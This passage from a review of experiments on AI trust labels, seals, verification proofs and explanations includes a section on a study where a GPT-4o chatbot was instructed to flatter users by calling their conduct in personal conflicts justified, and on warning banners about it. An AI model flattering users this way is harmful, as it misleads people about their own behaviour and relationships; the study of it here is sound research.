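| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Listing the EU's seven requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Listing the EU's seven requirements | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

In the second study, the label that listed the requirements raised trust more than the simple one, by 0.55 points for competence and 0.41 for benevolence and integrity. Its advantage for intention to use was only 0.25 points, and the researchers did not test that difference separately. de Almeida and colleagues conclude that detailed labels are better, contrary to earlier advice to keep them short. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the EU principles themselves, but participants saw only a brief list, and seven other reassuring phrases might have worked just as well.

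The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simple label had about twice the effect in the second study as in the first, although the scenario and recruitment method were the same. The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.63 points in the second study but by only 0.79 in the third. The third study gives the better estimate because it had the largest and most representative sample. In that study, trust rose by 13% to 16% of the scale's range, which is still substantial for a logo and a paragraph of text.

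The third study may nevertheless overstate how much a label increases trust. Its comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", but an ordinary website without a certificate wouldn't say so. Some of the difference could therefore come from this statement lowering trust in the comparison group.

The gains in benevolence and integrity are also odd. One statement on that scale was "MyJob cares about my well-being". A certificate can give applicants reason to think the company behind the software has considered their interests, but not that the software cares about them. De Almeida and colleagues argue that labels work mainly by raising trust in a system's competence. But in all three studies, trust in competence did not explain significantly more of the increase in intended use than trust in benevolence and integrity did. Participants rated their trust and intentions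 in the same questionnaire, so the results cannot establish that one caused the other.

### Effects on systems without a label

The third study also tested whether a label on one system lowers trust in another. Participants rated two systems, such as MyJob and a university admissions system called MyUni. One group saw a label on only the first system, and the other group saw no labels.

People who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of the unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 in the other group. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower. The differences in perceived benevolence and integrity were too small to distinguish from chance.

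Whether this spillover improves people's judgement depends on how common the label is. If nine in ten good tools have the label and few bad ones do, people are right to be wary of a tool without it. If the label is new and only one in ten good tools has it, most of the companies that lose trust will have done nothing wrong, and small developers that cannot yet afford an audit would probably suffer most.

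### A traffic light for trustworthiness

With a simple certificate, people cannot tell whether a system without one failed an audit or was never audited. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label that avoids this ambiguity by showing in green, yellow or red how well a product met the EU's seven requirements overall. Pfeuffer gave no rule for combining the requirements into one colour, arguing that objective criteria for doing so do not yet exist.

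One hundred German speakers in Germany and Austria each rated 16 fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green label and some without. The experiment paired labels with products at random, so the appearance of a particular fridge could not explain the results. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. Participants would also pay more for a product whose label showed a better rating, but the labels did not change their opinion of the brand.

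Pfeuffer reports the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For trust, the data were about 10²³¹ times more likely if the label had an effect than if it had no effect. Participants clearly responded to the colours, but the Bayes factor does not measure how large the response was. It is also unsurprising that they rated red products lower than green ones, since they had just learned that red meant low trustworthiness.

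In the 2026 experiment, people trusted products with no label about as much as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had found the same with data security and privacy labels in an experiment with 102 people. Those participants rated the unlabelled products before they knew about the labels, and may have chosen the middle of the scale because they had little to base a rating on. The 2026 experiment found the same pattern even though it mixed labelled and unlabelled products.

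A middling guess is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about a product, although Pfeuffer calls it a bias. But if the label is voluntary, a company whose product would get a red light has an incentive to leave the label off, because customers will then treat the product as yellow. This is a good argument for Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory, provided regulators can first agree on what the colours mean.

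### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Labels based on ethics principles usually contain the word "trustworthy", while an engineer might prefer "reliable". John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy compared the two words in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three driving scenarios and answer questions about accepting the technology.

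Describing the car's AI as "trustworthy" made no significant difference to how people judged the scenarios, but people who had read that description expected the technology to be easier to use and attributed more benevolence to it. Since neither group saw a car perform any better, these differences seem to reflect the pleasant wording more than a better-informed judgement.

### Who issues the label

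*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found no general effect of seals on trust in AI systems. Trust in the AI system rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The study was preregistered, which makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a favourable result.

This result fits signalling theory, since a certificate does little to reassure someone who thinks the certifier is careless or corrupt. But people who trust institutions may also accept new evidence more readily, so trust in the issuer may not explain the result. Researchers could test this by showing people the same seal, attributed at random to different issuers, and measuring their trust in the system.

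Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, randomised the certifier but asked a different question. They assigned each of 404 people in the UK to one of four certifiers and asked how far they approved of it certifying eight uses of AI, including medical imaging, predictive policing and mortgage pricing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

| Certifier | Average approval |
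|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Only the government's lead over the last two was statistically significant, and it came from health and public safety. Approval did not differ significantly between certifiers for finance or for social services such as housing and pensions. The researchers chose the UK partly because its citizens have little trust in government by European standards, so support for a government certifier may be stronger elsewhere.

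Participants approved of companies certifying themselves almost exactly as much as they approved of certification by a commercial auditor. According to signalling theory, the difference should matter a great deal, because a company can declare its own product sound with almost no effort or expense. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have imagined that a self-certifying company had something like an internal ethics board. Either way, people could trust a label that reads "meets the international standard" as if an outside auditor had checked the product, even if the company had certified itself.

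In the Swiss survey, 49% of answers to an open question about who should award a label named the government, 37% named a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% named a company. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they audit.

### What users and experts want from certification

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, but lay users viewed certification more favourably. Lay users wanted certified systems checked annually, whereas experts wanted a new check whenever a system changed. The experts' position is sounder for machine learning, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

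Many users also want to know how well a system works. Only 55% of the Swiss respondents agreed that the Digital Trust Label addressed their concerns about AI. One interviewee wanted to know whether a system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. Others worried that a label without a measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". In Wischnewski and colleagues' study, participants most wanted seals that verify the AI system, but they understood these seals least.

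*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) examines AI labels inspired by the EU's energy labels. These labels can show how a model's predictive performance compares with its use of resources. A similar label for a hiring tool might give the rate of wrongful rejections. The tool's makers would then have to measure that rate, and applicants could question a specific figure instead of a general claim that the tool is trustworthy.

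### Why the results differ

Scharowski and colleagues asked the same people to rate systems with and without a label, which draws attention to the label, and Pfeuffer did much the same. This design cannot fully explain the positive results, because de Almeida and colleagues compared separate groups and also found large effects. However, their participants read a paragraph about the label just before answering. On a real website, the label might be a small logo at the bottom of the page that many visitors would never notice.

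The use of convenience samples does not fully explain these results. De Almeida and colleagues' first study used a convenience sample and found gains in trust similar to those in the representative UK sample. Only their second study stands out, and its participants came from the same kind of source as those in the first. The young, well-educated people in the convenience samples may have inflated some of the figures, but a positive effect also appeared in the two samples that resembled a national population.

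The use of imaginary products probably matters more. Participants who have never used MyJob can judge it by almost nothing but its label. People who have used a real system can also judge it by experience, so the label should influence them less. *Certified But Imperfect* supports this. According to OwnYourAI, its 644 participants initially trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one, by 3.53 to 3.19, but the advantage faded after they had used the system. An unreliable system also disappointed people more if it was certified, because the certificate had raised their expectations. A company that certifies a poor product may therefore gain trust at first but lose more of it later.

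The studies' findings on stakes are compatible. Scharowski and colleagues found that the gain in trust was 2.5 points out of 100 larger for high-stakes uses, or about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. De Almeida and colleagues, who assigned stakes at random, found no significant difference, but their margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so they could easily have missed a difference that small. A label may be slightly more persuasive for hiring than for music, but neither study suggests that stakes determine whether it works at all.

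Another proposal is that a label adds nothing once trust passes a threshold. The Swiss figures seem to fit. Willingness to use AI rose by only 5 points for price comparison, where it started at 75, but by 28 points for hiring, where it started at 36. Some of this pattern could arise because the scale ends at 100, which leaves people who start near the top little room to move up. Other results count against a threshold. In the UK study, people initially considered high-stakes systems less competent than low-stakes ones, but the label raised the ratings of both by about the same amount. In Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment, people who already trusted AI in general responded more strongly to a green light than those who did not. If there is a threshold, most participants in these studies had not reached it.

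The identity of the issuer most plausibly explains Wischnewski and colleagues' result. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the product against criteria from an EU expert group. The Swiss participants learned about a label issued by a non-profit foundation, the kind of issuer many of them favoured. If people believed these descriptions, they had a reason to trust the system more. Outside an experiment, nobody gives users a favourable description of the certifier, and a seal from an unknown institution may have no effect.

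### Lessons from website seals

Online shops have used trust seals since the 1990s. The best-known American privacy seal came from the company TRUSTe. In a study of website safety, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The certificate was easy to obtain, and it was most useful to sites that had trouble winning customers' trust in other ways.

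In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. The company had promised to recheck every certified site each year but failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases. TRUSTe settled. Its customers paid for the certificates, so it had little reason to look hard for faults. AI certifiers that depend on fees from developers would face the same conflict of interest.

Some manufacturers put the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements, on goods that do not comply. Scharowski and colleagues note that this misuse encouraged the introduction of more quality labels, which confused consumers further. One of their interviewees compared the prospect of more labels to organic food in Switzerland, which already had about 20. Another dismissed the label's criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah" and admitted to often not reading such messages.

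Stricter rules can make a seal more informative. Edelman also examined BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat tougher requirements, and found that the sites it certified were of better quality on average.

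## Experiments that measure what people do

Most of the label experiments used only questionnaires, so they cannot show whether a label affects reliance. The rest studied decisions, some by paying people for choosing a good system and others by asking only what people would do.

### An unchecked, a certified and a verified adviser

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, come closest to a direct comparison of different kinds of assurance. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and costs. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four advisers:

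- Unchecked: an AI called FinBot, with no information about its quality.
- Certified: FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars. Participants read that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly.
- Verified: FinBot with a mathematical proof. Participants read that the proof guaranteed correct results but did not ensure that FinBot followed appropriate standards and processes.
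- Human: Holger Müller, a trained bank adviser whose certificate also covered processes.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every permitted input. Tausch and colleagues give an example for a robo-adviser. If x stands for a client's answers and f(x) for the portfolio that the adviser recommends, the property could be:

∀x: (RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))) ∧ (RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x)))

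Under this rule, every cautious client gets a low-risk portfolio, and only clients who accept risk may get a risky one. A program called a solver either confirms that the rule holds for all possible clients or finds one for whom it fails. This is a much stronger guarantee than the 3,000 test applications in the hiring example could provide. But the proof covers only the match between client and portfolio, so a verified adviser can still recommend investments that lose money.

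| | Unchecked | Certified | Verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Belief that one understands the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.1 points, or 3% of the scale's range. In de Almeida and colleagues' UK study, a label raised trust by 13% to 16% of the range. The wording may explain part of the difference, since FinBot's certificate came with a disclaimer and the UK comparison group read that their system had no label.

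The paper's subtitle asks whether verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior", but the experiment offers only weak evidence that it affected investment. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot than for the other two versions. However, many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, and when answers cluster like this, a few people can move the median a long way. The average was only about €4,300 higher than for the unchecked FinBot, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600 either way. A test that ranks the sums, which suits clustered answers better, gave a p-value of 0.42, so differences this large would be common even if the descriptions had no effect. The verified FinBot also had the largest share of people who invested nothing, at 7.5%.

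The proof may therefore have increased investment by as much as €12,000 or reduced it by as much as €3,000. Participants invested the most, on average, with the human adviser. Tausch and colleagues report that he received significantly more than the AI versions, but the number of people in their test matches a comparison with the unchecked FinBot alone.

The descriptions did make people more confident that they understood the adviser. Those who saw the verified FinBot agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" than those who saw the unchecked one. Neither the certificate nor the proof explains how FinBot picks investments, so some of this confidence was probably misplaced.

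The experiment is an imperfect test of behaviour because the money was imaginary. Participants received €3.07 whatever they decided, so they had little reason to think hard about the difference between a certificate and a proof. Many may not have understood the proof, since formal verification is unfamiliar and the explanation was short. Wischnewski and colleagues had already found that people understood verification seals less well than any other kind.

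The experiment is also an imperfect test of ethics principles against safety frameworks, because Tausch and colleagues summarise the certificate as one for "safe and ethical AI solutions", which combines the two. It does separate a check on processes, like the one behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, from a proof about results.

### When people see results

At the end of the experiment, participants learned how their adviser had performed over five imaginary years. Half of them, chosen at random, read about a gain of 10% a year, and the other half read about a loss of 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, or about one point on the five-point scale. This difference was far larger than any between the three versions of FinBot.

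Tausch and colleagues see this as a problem, because returns depend heavily on the market and a proof is better evidence of quality. But participants also read whether the adviser's strategy had succeeded or failed. That gave them some reason to change their opinion, since clients mainly want good returns and the proof did not guarantee any.

Other research suggests that what people see a system do influences them more than what they read about it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions and paid a bonus for accurate estimates of its quality. In the introduction, some participants saw no examples, others saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions, and one group also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's answer. The researchers also divided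 the cases into five sets so that the same system performed better for some participants than for others.

The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in their judgements than the introduction did. Only the warning about blurred and rotated photographs reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. The match did not steadily improve with experience.

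Trust based on experience can also be poorly calibrated. Fifteen cases are too few to judge a system well. Over 15 cases, a tool with 80% accuracy will match or beat one with 90% accuracy about three times in ten. To tell the two apart reliably, a user would need to see about 200 cases from each. People may also weigh their observations unevenly. *User Trust Dynamics*, by Yu, Conway and colleagues, found that a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

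OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment that measured trust, vigilance and reliance among people using an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. Before using it, people with a certified system were less vigilant, with a vigilance score of 3.67 compared with 3.87 for those with an uncertified one. The certificate's early advantage in trust faded with use, and afterwards the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance.

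Tausch and colleagues expected a failure to damage trust in the certified and verified advisers more, as it did for the certified system in the other experiment, but found no clear evidence of this. The type of failure may explain the difference. Their participants read about a single loss that was partly due to the market, while users of the unreliable system saw it make mistakes.

The certificate also led people with an unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but the measure, relative AI reliance, includes only cases in which the AI was right. The certificate could also have led people to accept more bad advice, as the label did in the earlier example of the recruiter.

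### Choosing between good and bad systems

Buyers usually have several AI products to choose from and cannot easily tell which are good. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof called this problem a "market for lemons", a lemon being a product with hidden defects. If buyers cannot recognise quality, they will not pay extra for it, and sellers of good products may leave the market. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose in such a market when their pay depends on the result.

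The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for every correct answer and received feedback after each decision. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

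Three, six or nine of the ten systems in the market were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high accuracy scores, so a low score always meant that a system was bad. But a third of the bad systems also had high scores, because a system can do well in tests and still fail on new data.

If λ is the share of bad systems, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a high score is good:

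(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3)

With six bad systems out of ten, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Someone who delegates to a high-scoring system can then expect to be right 0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 15% = 65% of the time. The same calculation for all three markets gives:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Correct answers if choosing a system at random | Correct answers if choosing a high-scoring system |
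|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

A person who is right 55% of the time should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, the person should delegate only if the scores are visible. When nine are bad, the person should ignore the systems, even if the scores are visible.

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were bad, but they did not adjust enough. They delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They also learned little from the feedback. When the researchers asked how many systems were bad, people in the market with three bad systems guessed too high and people in the other two markets guessed too low, and their guesses did not improve significantly.

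Showing the accuracy scores made no significant difference to how often people delegated, but people who saw them picked bad systems significantly less often in all three markets. In each task of ten decisions, they also got about 1.2 more answers right when the market had three bad systems and about 0.8 more when it had six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The scores helped people make better decisions without increasing their use of AI, which complicates the official claim that trustworthy AI will lead to wider use. A company that tracked only usage would have seen no benefit from publishing them.

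Another 30 people chose among one good system and nine bad ones, but could see the quality of each system's training data as well as its accuracy, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right per task than people who saw only names. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. If they had delegated every decision to it, they would have got about five more answers right out of 30.

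Answering alone would make sense only for someone who expected to be right at least 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations. Across the whole experiment, people who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which could reflect overconfidence or real skill. Willingness to take risks did not explain how often people delegated. People in the mushroom experiment described earlier were similarly reluctant to delegate.

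The exact 57.7% figure is uncertain because the group was so small. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and even those with a low score displayed an accuracy of about 65%. Real products with hidden defects would usually do less damage, so an accuracy score might be worth less to their users than it was in this market.

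### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Labels can also be used to reduce trust. Chatbots often tell users they are right when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from it. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

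One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic banner stated that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The impact banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Recent legislative proposals have focused on this type of disclosure, which meets part of the EU guidelines' transparency requirement. Most participants probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, since they had signed up to do so.

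The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. People also rated it as less objective and said they were less likely to use it again. These effects were small. The banners did not change how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared about them, and flattery may work through that feeling. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

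The researchers measured the chatbot's influence by asking participants whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. None of the banners significantly affected either answer. These questionnaire answers are closer to behaviour than a trust rating is, but the researchers did not check whether participants went on to apologise.

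The evidence that warnings have no influence is also weaker than the title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. The sycophancy banner reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03. The result for the impact banner was almost the same, so a reduction of 0.15 is still possible for both. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer, at least for the impact banner, whose interval excludes improvements above 0.09.

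### How far trust and behaviour come apart

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is "a gap between AI perception and AI influence". In the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, the differences in investment could easily have arisen by chance, so it is premature to suggest, as they do, that seals might affect behaviour unconsciously and make people invest more without reporting more trust.

Stated trust is related to behaviour. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted their adviser more also invested more, with a correlation of 0.46. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports stronger correlations in a study of repeated advice. When people's trust was higher, they more often accepted bad advice in the next round (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less often rejected good advice (−0.74 to −0.90).

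These higher figures are not directly comparable with the 0.46 for individual investors, because they come from grouping the interactions by trust level and comparing the groups' averages, which removes most of the differences between individual choices. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 10, with equal numbers at each level, and the share who follow the advice rises steadily from 40% at the bottom to 60% at the top. Across the eleven groups, the correlation between trust and the share following the advice would be a perfect 1.0, yet trust would account for less than 2% of the variation in individual choices.

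A general dislike of risk may also explain part of the correlation among investors, since people who considered the portfolio risky reported less trust and invested less. If so, a certificate that raised trust would not necessarily raise investment.

Even if trust does cause behaviour, a small change in trust should produce an even smaller change in what people do. Suppose the link between trust and behaviour in the flattery experiment was as strong as the one among investors, and entirely causal. The sycophancy banner lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, so it should have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.18 × 0.46 = 0.08 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues observed exactly this reduction. To detect it reliably, they would have needed about 2,450 people in each group, but they had about 650.

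The match could be a coincidence, but it shows that a weak label and a moderate link between trust and behaviour could explain the results without any special gap between what people think and what they do. Under either explanation, a certificate would probably have only a small effect on how many employers use a company's hiring tool.

The market experiment suggests that trust and use can also diverge because people may prefer to make a decision themselves even when they believe a system is accurate. Erlei and colleagues did not measure trust, so they cannot say how many participants felt this way. Asking participants how much they trusted the good system before each choice would help separate distrust from a wish for control.

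### What real stakes and repeated use would add

Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up with financial incentives and a longer explanation of formal verification. The incentives would give participants a reason to read the explanation carefully, and the follow-up would show whether the higher median investment was due to chance. Participants might still not choose sensibly, since those in Erlei and colleagues' study gave up money by refusing to delegate.

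A more informative experiment would also vary the adviser's quality independently of its certificate and let people invest over many rounds. Researchers could then see whether a certificate leads people to invest with good advisers or with any certified adviser, and how quickly people learn from experience to discount a misleading certificate. The bacterial infestation experiment varied both certification and reliability, and the market experiment had real pay and 30 rounds, but neither combined all these features.

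Repeated use can correct a mistaken first impression only if users find out when the system was wrong. Investors can see their returns, though luck makes these hard to interpret. A recruiter sees how new hires perform but rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, and an applicant may encounter the hiring tool only once. Neither could easily discover that a certified tool was rejecting good candidates, so a misleading certificate could influence people for much longer in hiring than it did in an experiment where people saw the system make mistakes.

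## Experiments on explanations, fairness and other features the principles ask for

People may respond to the features a principle requires even if they never see the principle or a label. To meet the EU's requirements on transparency, fairness and oversight, the company behind the hiring tool might show recruiters a chart of what lowered an applicant's score, state that the tool treats men and women equally, and let recruiters overrule it.

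### Explanations and trust across 90 studies

Explanations of AI decisions take several forms. A feature-based explanation lists the factors that raised or lowered a score, such as an applicant's grades. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome, such as two more years of experience. An example-based explanation presents similar cases.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) noted that the link between explanations and trust was not well established. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. On that estimate, explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

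The results also differed between studies much more than chance would produce. Judging by the spread Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. They combined studies of many kinds of AI and explanation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular design.

One study that Atf and Lewis discuss suggests that who built a tool can affect trust more than an explanation of how it works. Residents of a district of Vienna helped develop a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of its calculations but trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had built it.

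### Good and bad scores for job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice an algorithm's mistakes. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judged against ratings by six graduate students of organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

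Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, including work experience and English skills, had affected each score. The charts for the bad scores contained the same errors as the scores. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade and English had lowered the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have spotted the mistake.

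Participants' ratings differed from the accurate scores by 15 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by 27, so they adjusted more when the algorithm was wrong. But participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. The explanations made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

The explanations accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the bad scores. They also raised people's average rating of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, while stated trust hardly changed. Researchers relying on a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the charts were harmless.

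Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would help people notice errors. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so other researchers need to replicate the result. The experiment also covered only one type of chart. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, and the main results held when the researchers accounted for this.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and paid little attention to its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasoning led people to defer to wrong recommendations. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanation interfaces improved understanding and trust but also increased over-reliance. People who trusted the system more accepted more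 of its advice, both good and bad.

The type of explanation can affect how much people rely on an AI. Federico Maria Cau and Lucio Davide Spano tested several types in a loan approval task with 288 people, summarised in CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025). Feature-based explanations did not improve the accuracy of people's decisions. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but when the AI was right, these explanations led them to rely on it more and with less mental effort. People also relied on the AI more when its stated confidence was high, which helps only if its high-confidence answers are usually right.

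### Explanations compared with seals

Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues (2025), in *Explained or Certified?*, tested explanations and seals in the same experiment. The 436 participants told an AI breakfast guide about their preferences and dietary restrictions. They then saw an explanation of how it worked, a seal, both, or neither. The figures here come from a summary, OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*

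People who saw only the explanation scored 8.50 out of 11 on a test of how the guide worked, and those who saw both the explanation and the seal scored 8.75. Those who saw neither scored about 7.9. Explanations also made people feel they understood the guide better. But trust did not rise significantly with the explanation, the seal or both. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither.

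If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between those two averages has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the seal could still have had a small benefit, like the gain in the Swiss survey of labels. The seal was new, with no established institution behind it, and people had little to lose from a bad breakfast suggestion.

People could understand the guide better without trusting it more, since knowing that it filters recipes by dietary restrictions gives them little reason to expect better recipes. An explanation should increase trust only if people learn from it that the system works better than they had assumed.

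Experiments on detecting disinformation have produced conflicting results. *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared three working prototypes that had explanation features with a version that had none, in an online study of 344 people. The features, which included confidence scores and details of potentially misleading content, did not in themselves increase trust or make the tool easier to use. They sometimes made people less certain and less likely to agree with the AI's classification. Older users had more difficulty understanding the system.

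By contrast, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* reports that explanation features increased trust in an experiment on a similar task with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Participants also rated the AI as more useful and easier to understand. Either result could be good or bad for users. The loss of agreement was harmful if the explanations led people to reject correct classifications, but it was an improvement if they helped people find errors.

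In a 2026 experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, some participants saw only visual explanations and others also saw text written by a language model. The text increased people's trust and their belief that they understood the AI. Because everyone saw the visual explanations, the experiment measured what the text added. Fluent text can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones, as in the neuroradiology study.

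### Whether people notice unfairness

In an early experiment on fairness and trust in 2022, Alessa Angerschmid and colleagues asked people about imaginary AI-assisted decisions on health insurance and medical treatment, and varied how fair they said the system was. Trust fell when participants read that fairness was low but did not rise when they read that it was high. People may regard fairness as a minimum requirement, in which case a company would gain little trust by announcing that its system was fair.

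The researchers told participants in that experiment how fair the system was, but users of a real tool usually have to notice unfairness themselves. In 2024, Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested whether explanations help people do this. Their participants saw an AI's predictions of people's occupations, based on short biographies, with the words that influenced each prediction highlighted.

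When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and clearly associated with gender, participants overrode more of the guesses that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotyped mistakes. The explanations did not help them tell right guesses from wrong ones in either case. Participants seem to have judged the AI by whether its reasons looked acceptable, which is a poor test of whether its results are fair.

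A hiring tool could pass that test while discriminating. Suppose it lowers the scores of people with employment gaps. A recruiter might consider the gaps a reasonable factor, even if most of the people who lose interviews because of them are mothers.

Explanations of single decisions also leave out the comparison between groups that most fairness metrics require. In the earlier example, the tool selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B. If a recruiter looked at ten random applicants from each group, there would be about a 40% chance that the tool had selected at least as many from group B as from group A. The recruiter would need figures for hundreds of applicants to see the difference reliably, and would then have to choose between competing metrics.

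The errors in the experiment on job applicants were much easier to notice. Hunsicker and colleagues made the bad scores 40% too low, after a pilot study that also tried 20% and 30%. All three bad scores appeared together. A smaller penalty that affected only some applicants would probably be harder to notice.

### Whether a human in the loop catches errors

Human oversight can make people more willing to use an algorithm when they do the overseeing themselves. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were more likely to choose an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could change them only slightly. A little control may therefore encourage people to use an algorithm even if it is too limited to let them correct the algorithm's worst mistakes.

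An applicant has no such control and depends on the recruiter to catch errors. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, participants did part of a recruiter's job. They adjusted the algorithm's bad scores but still gave lower ratings when its score was lower. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen.

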